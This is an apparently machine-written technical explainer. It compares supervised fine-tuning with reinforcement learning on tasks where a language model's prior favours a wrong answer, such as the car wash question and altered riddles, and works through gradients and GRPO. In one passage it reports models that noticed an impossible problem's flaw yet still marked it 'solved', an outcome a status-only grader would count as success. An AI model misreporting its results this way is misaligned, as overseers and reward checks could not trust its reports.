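# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on counterintuitive tasks

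## The two training methods and what makes a task counterintuitive

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways to change how a language model answers once it has learned to predict text. In SFT, the model trains on correct answers that a person or another model wrote. In RL, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Both can raise a model's score on a new task, but they differ most on counterintuitive tasks, where the model's most probable answer is wrong and it rarely or never produces the right one.

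### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In sampling, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a question, and a user sees one answer drawn from that distribution.

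One example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026, in which someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many models, asked each model the question once. Forty-two answered "walk" and eleven answered correctly. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were correct every time. Most of the difference is presumably luck, because some of the eleven had a fair amount of probability on both answers and happened to give the correct one the first time.

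The probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers before a stage of training begins are its prior for that stage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured such probabilities directly for the car wash, with the distance set at 100 metres. They used seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and inspect. Six favoured walking. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by that of "drive", averaged between 2.2 and 13.8 depending on the model. If those are the only two answers, log-odds of 2.2 mean that "drive" still has a probability of about 10%. At 13.8 it has about one chance in a million. (Li and colleagues forced an immediate answer. A model that first writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, may end up with quite different odds.)

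Both models are wrong most of the time, so a test that samples one answer from each would probably score them the same. They differ in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each draw is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@8 is about 57% for the first model and about eight in a million for the second. Even with a thousand draws, the second model would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing "drive".

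### Learning from another's answer and from one's own

For SFT, someone has to write a demonstration, for example "Drive, because the car has to be at the car wash." Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that each token in this sentence becomes more probable after the ones before it. The demonstration gives the model something to learn from whatever its prior, even if it would have produced that sentence only once in a million tries. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes SFT as imitation of an expert and notes the obvious drawback that the result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. The basic procedure also doesn't mark which part of the sentence matters, so it treats the word "drive" and the reason about the car alike, as tokens to make more probable.

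In RL, the model trains on its own answers instead of a supplied sentence. Suppose it samples eight answers to the car wash question, and each gets a reward of 1 for "drive" or 0 for "walk". A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests for code and exact-match checks as typical cases. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For the model with a 10% chance of "drive", a set of eight will contain a correct answer more often than not, and training can reinforce it. For the one-in-a-million model, all eight answers will almost certainly be "walk" and score zero, so training has no correct answer to reinforce, even though the reward is accurate.

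Whether a model learns from another's answers or its own affects both whether it starts to change and how far it moves from the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that RL on a model's own answers tends towards solutions close to the starting model, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. Staying close is an advantage when the starting model is right about most things, but it is less clearly desirable on the car wash question.

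### Counterintuitive for which model?

A task is counterintuitive for a model when the model's prior favours a wrong answer and gives the right one little probability, so the same question can be counterintuitive for one model but not another. GPT-OSS-120B, the seventh model that Li and colleagues measured, gave "drive" a probability of roughly 92%, again assuming that "walk" and "drive" are the only options. Small changes to the question can also affect whether it is counterintuitive. The six failing models switched to "drive" at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so the question is not counterintuitive for any of them when the car wash is 5 kilometres away.

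The definition concerns a model's answers, and a model can have a good prior for a poor reason. GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking even when the errand was coffee 10 metres away, which is largely why it got the car wash question right. To detect this, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. For example, walking is fine if the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash. After the edit, ten models still chose the action that the missing condition would have required in 12% to 39% of tries, compared with about 10% for human raters. Rewarding "drive" on car wash questions alone would equally reward a model that recommends driving everywhere, so a test of what training taught needs both questions in each pair.

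A task can be difficult without being counterintuitive. On such a task, the model has no reliable way to reach the right answer, but it also has no strong tendency towards one wrong answer, so its errors can vary. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,777 puzzles that people had written for an online forum and left them unchanged. The best model, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8% of a shared set of 255, and all nine models failed on 17 puzzles. Most of these failures probably reflect difficulty alone, but a score isn't enough to establish that. Models also tend to fail on the same puzzles, but this doesn't settle the question either, because difficulty alone could produce the same pattern.

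*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took problems with a standard solution method and changed one condition so that the method no longer applied. It also calculated in advance which wrong numbers the standard method would give. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly those numbers. Scattered arithmetic errors would not agree like that, so the models seem to have a prior that puts most of its weight on one familiar mistake.

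### Four kinds of counterintuitive task

An arbitrary hidden rule is the purest case, since general knowledge doesn't lead to it. Sarı, in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs Reinforcement Learning*, invented a lender that sends every applicant whose founder once worked at Google or Facebook to manual review, regardless of finances. But an arbitrary rule need not be counterintuitive in the sense used here. In *Do models say what they learn?*, RL taught a small model to approve Canadian loan applicants and reject American ones in about 150 training steps. That task allowed only two answers, so the model was presumably often giving the right one before training.

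With the altered riddle, by contrast, the model has seen too much relevant material. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If the last word is changed to Monday, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model trained on many copies of the original may well still answer that Friday is the horse.

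Some tasks require the model to reason from a premise contrary to fact. If the sun rose in the west, for example, shadows at dawn would point east, though nearly everything written about them implies west. The model's prior is correct about the real world but leads to the wrong answer here. A capable model will probably get this example right, in which case the task is not counterintuitive for that model. Tests that change a rule of mathematics are a more demanding version of this kind of task.

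A task can also be counterintuitive because it has no answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses 30 mechanics problems in pairs, with one version sound and the other impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but cannot pull down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimetres, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downward. The correct reply is that the problem cannot be solved as stated. Textbook problems nearly always have a solution, so the natural response is to give a number.

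Two of the newest models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems without being warned that some might be flawed, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at mechanics does not explain the gap. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible ones. This kind of question is mostly no longer counterintuitive for the best models, at least in mechanics.

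Yang and Wang also found a failure relevant to rewards. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still marked the original as "solved". A program that reads only the final status would record these replies as ordinary solutions.

### How models do on altered riddles

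The most careful test of altered riddles is by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each so that the trick disappeared and a literal answer was enough. Nine models answered all 60 versions ten times each. A hundred adults answered six apiece, on paper. The models and the people failed in opposite directions:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
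|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also tested memorisation by giving the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is close to a direct observation of a prior hurting performance. But memorising a riddle does not make the mistake inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet their scores on the altered ones are 51 points apart. Some difference in how the two models were developed must explain this gap, but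 the experiment cannot identify it.

These figures call for some caution because they come from only thirty riddles. Many of the altered riddles still end by asking how this is possible, even when nothing needs explaining, as with a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves three days later. That wording encourages a search for a trick. All nine models also answered with extended reasoning switched off, and none belongs to the generation of GPT-6-Astra and Fable 5.1.

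Reasoning probably helps, but other tests suggest that it does not remove the problem. In the environmental-science test, turning it on narrowed every model's performance gap between normal and altered problems but never closed it. Li and colleagues left reasoning at its default setting for their paired questions. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, and the average model correctly chose driving 46% of the time.

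Older results, now outdated, show the same pattern more strongly. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the test dated from October 2024 to May 2025. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated a stock solution that no longer fitted.

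Li and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, a better prompt. They tried three prompts on four models each, including an instruction to list, before answering, the conditions that must hold. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, and it was small. The remaining option is training, and Fascendini and colleagues say that whether fine-tuning can reduce the bias is still an open question.

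Most experiments that compare SFT with RL use small open models and ordinary mathematics, where the starting model often has a reasonable chance of producing a right answer. How far their results apply to counterintuitive tasks has to be judged case by case. Three questions matter when reading them. The first is whether SFT teaches a model the rule that produced a demonstrated answer or only what such answers look like. The second is what RL can discover when the right answer is nearly absent from the model's own samples. The third is whether SFT followed by RL gets the benefits of both, with demonstrations making the right answer possible and rewards making it reliable, or whether SFT leaves habits that RL cannot undo.

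## How supervised fine-tuning copies a way of answering

Training by SFT needs a measure of how poorly the model predicts a demonstration. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. Since that probability is a product over tokens, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

loss = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

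Here x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration. With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. A few improbable tokens can therefore make up most of the loss on a long answer.

During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different. In use, it continues from its own text instead. Jiang and colleagues connect this mismatch to compounding errors, a known weakness of imitation. An early mistake can lead to text unlike any demonstration, where further mistakes are more likely.

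### One update, step by step

In a simplified version of the car wash demonstration, the first word can be only "drive", which is the demonstrated word and has probability p, or "walk", which has probability 1 − p. The model computes a score for each word, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each score. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the gradient for the demonstrated token as its probability minus one, and for every other token as that token's probability. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the score of "drive" goes up in proportion to 1 − p and the score of "walk" goes down by the same amount.

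Suppose each update moves the scores by exactly 1 − p, where p is the current probability of "drive". If "drive" starts at 10%, its score rises by 0.9 and the score of "walk" falls by 0.9, which brings "drive" to about 40%. A second update brings it to 69%. If "drive" starts at one in a million, the first update moves the scores by almost 1, the largest possible amount, but the probability only rises to about seven in a million. The next update is just as large, and after eight updates "drive" is the more probable word. That is four times as many updates as in the first case, for a starting probability 100,000 times lower. Real training changes weights that all questions share, usually in much smaller steps, so these counts are only an illustration.

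The logarithm causes this. If training instead minimised 1 − p, which also falls as the demonstrated answer becomes more probable, the push would be p(1 − p), or about one millionth for the one-in-a-million answer. Jiang and colleagues describe the same property by saying that SFT behaves like RL in which only the demonstrated answer earns a reward, equal to one divided by that answer's probability.

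*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two losses on tasks where the starting models had strong, middling and weak priors. On mathematics, two of the models already gave the tokens of the training answers an average probability of about 0.8. On puzzles made of large letters drawn with text characters, the average was about 0.01. The usual loss did better on the puzzles, though the advantage is clear for only one model. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them with the usual loss and none with the alternative, while three other models stayed below 2% with either loss. On medical questions, the two losses were about equal.

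On mathematics, the order reversed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 17.0% over five tests after training with the usual loss and 32.8% with the alternative. Leaving out tokens the model gave a probability below 0.2 helped about as much. The usual loss pushes the model hardest toward improbable tokens, and when a model is already good at a task, many of the improbable tokens in a demonstration are presumably just another author's habits.

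The puzzles only approximate a counterintuitive task, because a weak prior is not quite the same as a confidently wrong one. But the gradient depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token, so the argument for a strong push still applies. SFT can make a particular improbable answer probable, though it is harder to establish what else the model learns with it.

### Why format comes first

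One update usually averages the gradients from a batch of examples. Suppose all 32 demonstrations in a batch give a one-word recommendation followed by "because" and a reason. They all push the model towards that format, but their contents push it in many different directions, and some of those pushes cancel. The updates reinforce tone and length in the same way if the demonstrations are consistent about them.

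Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, measured how much of early fine-tuning is learning the answer format. They trained mT5, a Google model with 13 billion weights, to answer "True" or "False" to whether one sentence follows from another. They then computed the gradient twice on the same inputs, once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled. From shuffled labels, the model can learn to answer "True" or "False" but not when to use which. At the start of training the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1, so nearly all of the early learning was about format. After 400 steps the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

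The format also spread to questions where it made no sense. After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though the prompt included an example of a proper answer. When asked to summarise a news report about a Formula One race, the trained model replied "True". Wang and colleagues avoided this by first training a small removable component to learn the format, then training the model itself. With the component removed, the model correctly wrote that Lewis Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix. Before any fine-tuning, it had named the British Grand Prix instead. The format could therefore be separated from at least some of the skill. A task with two one-word answers is an extreme case, and longer, more varied demonstrations should produce a milder effect.

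On the car wash question, a model at this early stage might well answer "Walk, because it is only 50 metres away", which has exactly the right format.

### Is fine-tuning superficial?

If format is so easy to learn, it may be most of what fine-tuning teaches. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *LIMA* as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that later training mainly teaches it which format, of the many it knows, to use with users. They trained a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 demonstrations, chosen to be varied in subject and uniform in style. In 43% of cases across 300 test prompts, human raters liked its answers at least as much as those of GPT-4, then the leading model.

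Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the same thing token by token. They took answers written by a tuned model and checked how the base model would have ranked each token. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Many of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank". This is good evidence that the two models are similar, but a count of tokens is a poor guide to how much the answers differ. On the car wash question, changing one token out of fifty could determine whether the answer is correct.

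Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasingly large sets of examples and used GPT-4o to sort the models' errors by type. On school mathematics and on questions that require combining two facts, formatting errors had largely levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling beyond 1,000.

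They also trained one model on the 1,000 LIMA demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA model scored 14.7% and the GSM8K model scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%. Raters who go by style can evidently miss a large difference in correctness, so preference scores are weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

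These results don't show whether the additional examples taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) restated the hypothesis so that it no longer depends on that distinction. They ask how long a program must be to get a given model to a given score, counting any examples, prompts or additional weights the program contains. For Olmo3-32B, an open base model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of text) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding is no longer an objection to the restated hypothesis, because a higher target score may need a longer program.

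The restated hypothesis is convincing for tasks like GSM8K, but its implications for counterintuitive tasks are less clear. The lender's arbitrary rule about founders from Google or Facebook fits in one sentence, so a short program could supply it. But the program's length measures how much information the model lacks, not how strongly the model's prior favours something else or how reliably fine-tuning would overcome that prior.

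Demonstrations that teach only format can still help prepare a model for RL, as *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found with a small model. But on their own, they would not correct a model's wrong answer to a counterintuitive question.

### Wording, rule or procedure

A model can learn at least three different things from the same demonstrations: their wording, an input-output rule that links some feature of the question to an answer, and a procedure for working out the answer that it can reuse on other kinds of questions.

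Suppose every demonstration in a training set concerns work on a car: washing it, changing its tyres or changing its oil. Each one reads "Drive, because the car has to be at the ..." and names the place. One model learns to open every answer about a short trip with these words. Another learns the rule that one drives to businesses that service cars and walks everywhere else nearby. A third learns to check what the errand requires at the destination. Their answers for a distance of 50 metres would be:

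| Errand | Wording | Rule | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Buy a gift card at the car wash | Drive | Drive | Walk |
| Buy a carton of milk | Drive | Walk | Walk |
| Collect a sofa from a shop | Drive | Walk | Drive |

All three models could give the training demonstrations a probability close to 1, which would bring their loss close to zero. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens, so two models that agree on those have the same loss however much they differ elsewhere. Adding the gift card question to the training set would eliminate the simple rule, but a slightly longer rule with an exception for gift cards would still fit. Only questions outside the training set can show which of the three ways of answering a model has learned, and judging by the table, one such question isn't enough.

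Including an explanation in the demonstration doesn't solve the problem. A model writes from left to right, so in "Drive, because the car has to be at the car wash" the answer is fixed before the reason appears. If the reason comes first, the answer can depend on it, but the model may still learn the two as one long phrase.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make a similar point about whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. They argue that neither accuracy nor loss cleanly separates the two cases, because both measures can improve in either one. They also explain why a single example is sometimes enough to identify the task. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. If those are the only candidates, one demonstration decides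 between them. A car wash demonstration refutes the rule that one should walk all short distances, but several other rules are still consistent with it.

*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) measured how often, during training, a model reached the right final answer to a training question before it had memorised the worked solution. This figure closely matched accuracy on new questions across several models and tasks. It can show that a model has only memorised solutions, but it probably can't distinguish a narrow rule from a general procedure if the new questions resemble the old ones.

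A more direct test is to change a problem's logic while keeping most of its wording, as the altered riddles do. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) did this with puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Changing what one islander says can change who is a knight. This doesn't test whether procedures learned through SFT or RL survive larger changes to the rules.

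### Does fine-tuning easily override a prior?

The arithmetic of a single update suggests that overriding a prior should be easy, since the least probable answer gets the strongest push. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, provide one of the more direct tests of this. They gave models a premise about cause and effect and then asked a yes-or-no question that required combining it with what the model already knew. Guessing would score 50%. The premises were of four kinds:

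- Some repeated what the model knew, for example that heavy rain causes flooding. The question was whether heavy rain damages infrastructure.
- Some added a fact, for example that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. The question was whether heavy rain improves his health.
- Some contradicted what the model knew, for example that heavy rain makes deserts expand. The question was whether heavy rain helps cacti grow.
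- Some were irrelevant, for example that fatty food causes heart attacks. The question was whether heavy rain leads to flooding.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o with three passes over 160 examples that included worked reasoning. For comparison, they tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, since GPT-5 was not available for fine-tuning. When the premise repeated known facts, every version scored at least 90%. When the premise added a fact, the models without fine-tuning scored between 60% and 75%, and fine-tuning raised GPT-4o to about 90%. When the premise contradicted what the model knew, accuracy was close to 50%, and fine-tuning raised it only slightly.

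So fine-tuning helped a great deal where the model had no strong prior, but very little where its prior conflicted with the premise. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT easily overrides a prior, but it is consistent with the gradient, which pushes strongly toward a particular answer to a particular question. In this test each premise altered a different fact, so there was no fixed answer to make more probable. The model had to learn to set aside one piece of knowledge for one question while still using the rest.

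The result is limited evidence about counterintuitive tasks. If the model had answered every question from stored knowledge, its accuracy on contradictory premises should have been well below 50%. Yamin and colleagues report that the answers swung between the premise and the stored facts, which suggests confusion more than a consistent bias. Some of the questions are also debatable, since it isn't obvious that a desert created by heavy rain would suit a cactus. The study used only 160 examples and a model that is now more than two years old, and more examples or a stronger starting model might well give better results.

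Large commercial models have also had other training, some of which rewards sticking to known facts, and this could be why they resist a false premise. To remove that complication, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations until the models could combine two facts to reach a conclusion absent from the training data. They then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three types of counterfactual question. In the first type, the premise changed the first of the two facts. In the second, it changed the second fact, as in "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" In the third, the premise was irrelevant, as in "If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?"

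The small models quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the premise named. This shortcut gives the right answer for Paris and Italy but the wrong one for New York and Canada. The models never became good at irrelevant premises, although a third of their fine-tuning examples had one. Their difficulty was the opposite of GPT-4o's, since they followed the premise too readily. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned, showed some of the same tendency, as its accuracy on irrelevant premises fell after training.

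In a control experiment, the same small models learned to write out their intermediate steps on ordinary factual questions, which is mainly a change of format, and reached 100% on new questions. Forgetting caused by fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain their failure on counterfactual questions. The models could also learn the counterfactual task. When Yamin and colleagues mixed counterfactual examples in from the beginning of training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type.

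People writing demonstrations for a counterintuitive task can include questions where the familiar answer is still correct, such as the one about the gift card at the car wash. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough, because the small models were trained on many such examples and still learned the shortcut.

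## How reinforcement learning works on a model's own answers

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe most RL for language models as supervised learning on the model's own outputs. SFT adjusts the weights to make a demonstration more probable. RL does the same with an answer sampled from the model, except that it first multiplies the step by a number based on the answer's score. A positive number makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

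### The policy gradient

RL researchers call the model's distribution over answers its policy. A policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The simplest one, REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), multiplies each weight update by the reward itself.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is then p, the probability that a sampled answer is right. Finding the direction that raises p might seem to require a list of all the right answers. It doesn't, because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Sampling supplies the first factor automatically, since the model produces each answer y as often as its probability π(y) implies. Averaging over samples therefore gives

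∇p = average of r(y) · ∇log π(y)

where r(y) is the reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A program only has to check the answers that turn up.

Suppose a question has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p. SFT with that answer as the demonstration maximizes log p, while RL maximizes p. Both are highest at p = 1, but log p has a much steeper slope when p is small.

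Subtracting the same number from every reward makes individual updates less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because its effects on the updates for all possible answers cancel out when weighted by the answers' probabilities. The number is usually the average reward, and an answer's reward minus this average is called its advantage.

### GRPO on one question

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for tasks with checkable answers, estimates the average reward from several answers to the same question. Take the car wash model with a 10% chance of "drive", and suppose that one of its eight samples is right:

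1. The model samples seven answers of "walk" and one of "drive".
2. A program scores "drive" 1 and "walk" 0.
3. The mean score is 0.125. Subtracting it leaves 0.875 for "drive" and −0.125 for each "walk".
4. The spread of the scores, measured by their standard deviation, is 0.33. Dividing by it gives advantages of 2.65 and −0.38.
5. Training multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, averages the results and updates the weights.

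With four right answers and four wrong ones, the advantage would be 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, so a lone right answer is reinforced much more strongly than one of several right answers. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens that did not affect the outcome.

If all eight answers are "walk", the mean score is 0 and so is every difference from it, so the group has no effect on the weights. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same happens when all the answers are right. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because if each wrong answer scores −50, the mean is also −50 and the differences are still 0.

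In groups of eight sampled answers, a right answer with a probability of 1% appears in 7.7% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% in 0.8%. Some methods add a correct answer from another source to the group. Without that addition, no refinement of the policy gradient can make up for a model that never produces a right answer, as Davis and Recht point out.

A right answer can also be rare because it takes many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand tries. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this case mathematically for a simplified model that can already do each step. When RL rewards only the final answer, the model learns to chain steps up to a critical length, beyond which the gradient is almost zero. SFT gets past that length because a demonstration gives immediate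 feedback.

### How quickly a rare answer grows

The two-word version of the car wash question shows how much slower RL is than SFT when the right answer is rare. Let p be the probability of "drive", and let training adjust the log-odds of "drive" against "walk" directly. As calculated earlier, an SFT demonstration of "drive" gives a push of 1 − p. Under plain RL, the model has to sample "drive" first, which happens with probability p, so the average push is p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, this is a hundredth of the push from SFT.

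If the log-odds move at a speed equal to the push, raising the right answer's probability from a small p₀ to 0.5 takes about ln(1/p₀) + 1 units of time with SFT and slightly more than 1/p₀ with plain RL. Making the right answer a hundred times rarer adds less than five units to the SFT time and multiplies the RL time by nearly a hundred.

GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the spread. In a very large group the spread is √(p(1 − p)), so the push becomes √(p(1 − p)) and the time falls to about 2/√p₀. Most of this benefit disappears in small groups. When one answer in eight is right, the spread is 0.33 and the right answer's advantage is 2.65, whether p is 5% or one in a million. For very rare answers, GRPO with groups of eight is therefore only about 2.65 times as fast as plain RL.

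| Starting probability of "drive" | SFT | Plain RL | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| One in a million | 15 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 380,000 |

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The earlier SFT example needed only eight updates from a starting probability of one in a million because each update moved the scores of both words. The RL figures are averages. In an actual run where the right answer is rare, nothing would change for long stretches, and then a single group of answers would cause a jump.

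Other ways of weighting the answers have the same limit. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) divides by the number of right answers in the group instead of by the spread. With enough samples, this gives the same push as SFT, but with T samples, the push on a very rare answer is at most about T times as strong as in plain RL.

Davis and Recht argue that the choice between these methods matters less than it seems, and they see no reason to prefer any of them to maximizing p itself. Each method maximizes some increasing function of p, so for a single question they all have the same best solution. But they can take very different amounts of time to reach it, and on a counterintuitive question the difference between ten units of time and ten thousand may decide whether training gets there at all.

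### Is the problem only one of finding the answer?

More sampling isn't a complete remedy for RL's difficulties, because the gradient can be small even when right answers turn up. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient for a question is small whenever the rewards of the model's answers have little spread, even if all those rewards are poor. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that RL needs time at least on the order of one over the squared spread, while SFT needs at most on the order of the logarithm of one over the spread. With two answers, the squared spread is p(1 − p), which agrees with the table.

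Their experiments used small image and text classifiers. They first trained each one to spread its probability over several labels for every example, including some chosen at random. They then changed the correct label of some examples to one outside that set. With so few possible labels, they could calculate RL's average update exactly instead of estimating it from samples. RL still failed to learn the new labels in a reasonable time, whereas SFT learned them quickly. This is fairly close to a counterintuitive task, because earlier training had taught the classifiers to favour labels that were now wrong, but it involved no reasoning or free text.

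Larger steps also enlarge the updates from every other question, so they don't solve the problem. Razin and colleagues tried higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied answers on a reading-comprehension task with T5, an older Google language model, but none raised the reward on the training questions.

Tajwar and colleagues found a similar gap on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph. When the initial success rate was low, REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with a very large number of samples per image, while ordinary supervised training improved steadily. The model did not start out favoring a particular wrong answer, so the rarity of correct answers was enough on its own to stall RL.

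*Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves that, without dividing by the spread, the expected squared size of an update is largest when the model gets a question right half the time. Choosing such questions for training would tend to exclude those on which the prior is wrong, though it is sensible for most purposes.

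Some RL recipes also deliberately limit how much training changes the model. In RL from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that training then usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a constant τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. In the two-answer case, with a reward of 1 for "drive", the best trade-off between reward and penalty adds 1/τ to the log-odds of "drive". If τ is 0.1, a model that started at 10% can end above 99.9%, but one that started at one in a million ends at about 2%.

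### A rare right action in a game

The car wash calculation treats a single question, but a real model learns from many at once. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models whose prior they could set. They trained the models from scratch on nine million text games about obstacles such as a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest, though it fails by chance one time in five. In 5% of chests, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work than trying the key again.

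They controlled how often the starting model would make this switch by changing how often the switch appeared in the training games. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for getting past the obstacle within a limited number of moves. Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer.

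In those failed runs, RL also cut the small probability that the starting model had given to the switch by a quarter to a half. The key usually works, so most of the rewards went to using it. RL can therefore strengthen a prior that is right on most training questions even on the few where it is wrong. This is worse than the effect of a group of answers that are all wrong, which would leave the prior unchanged.

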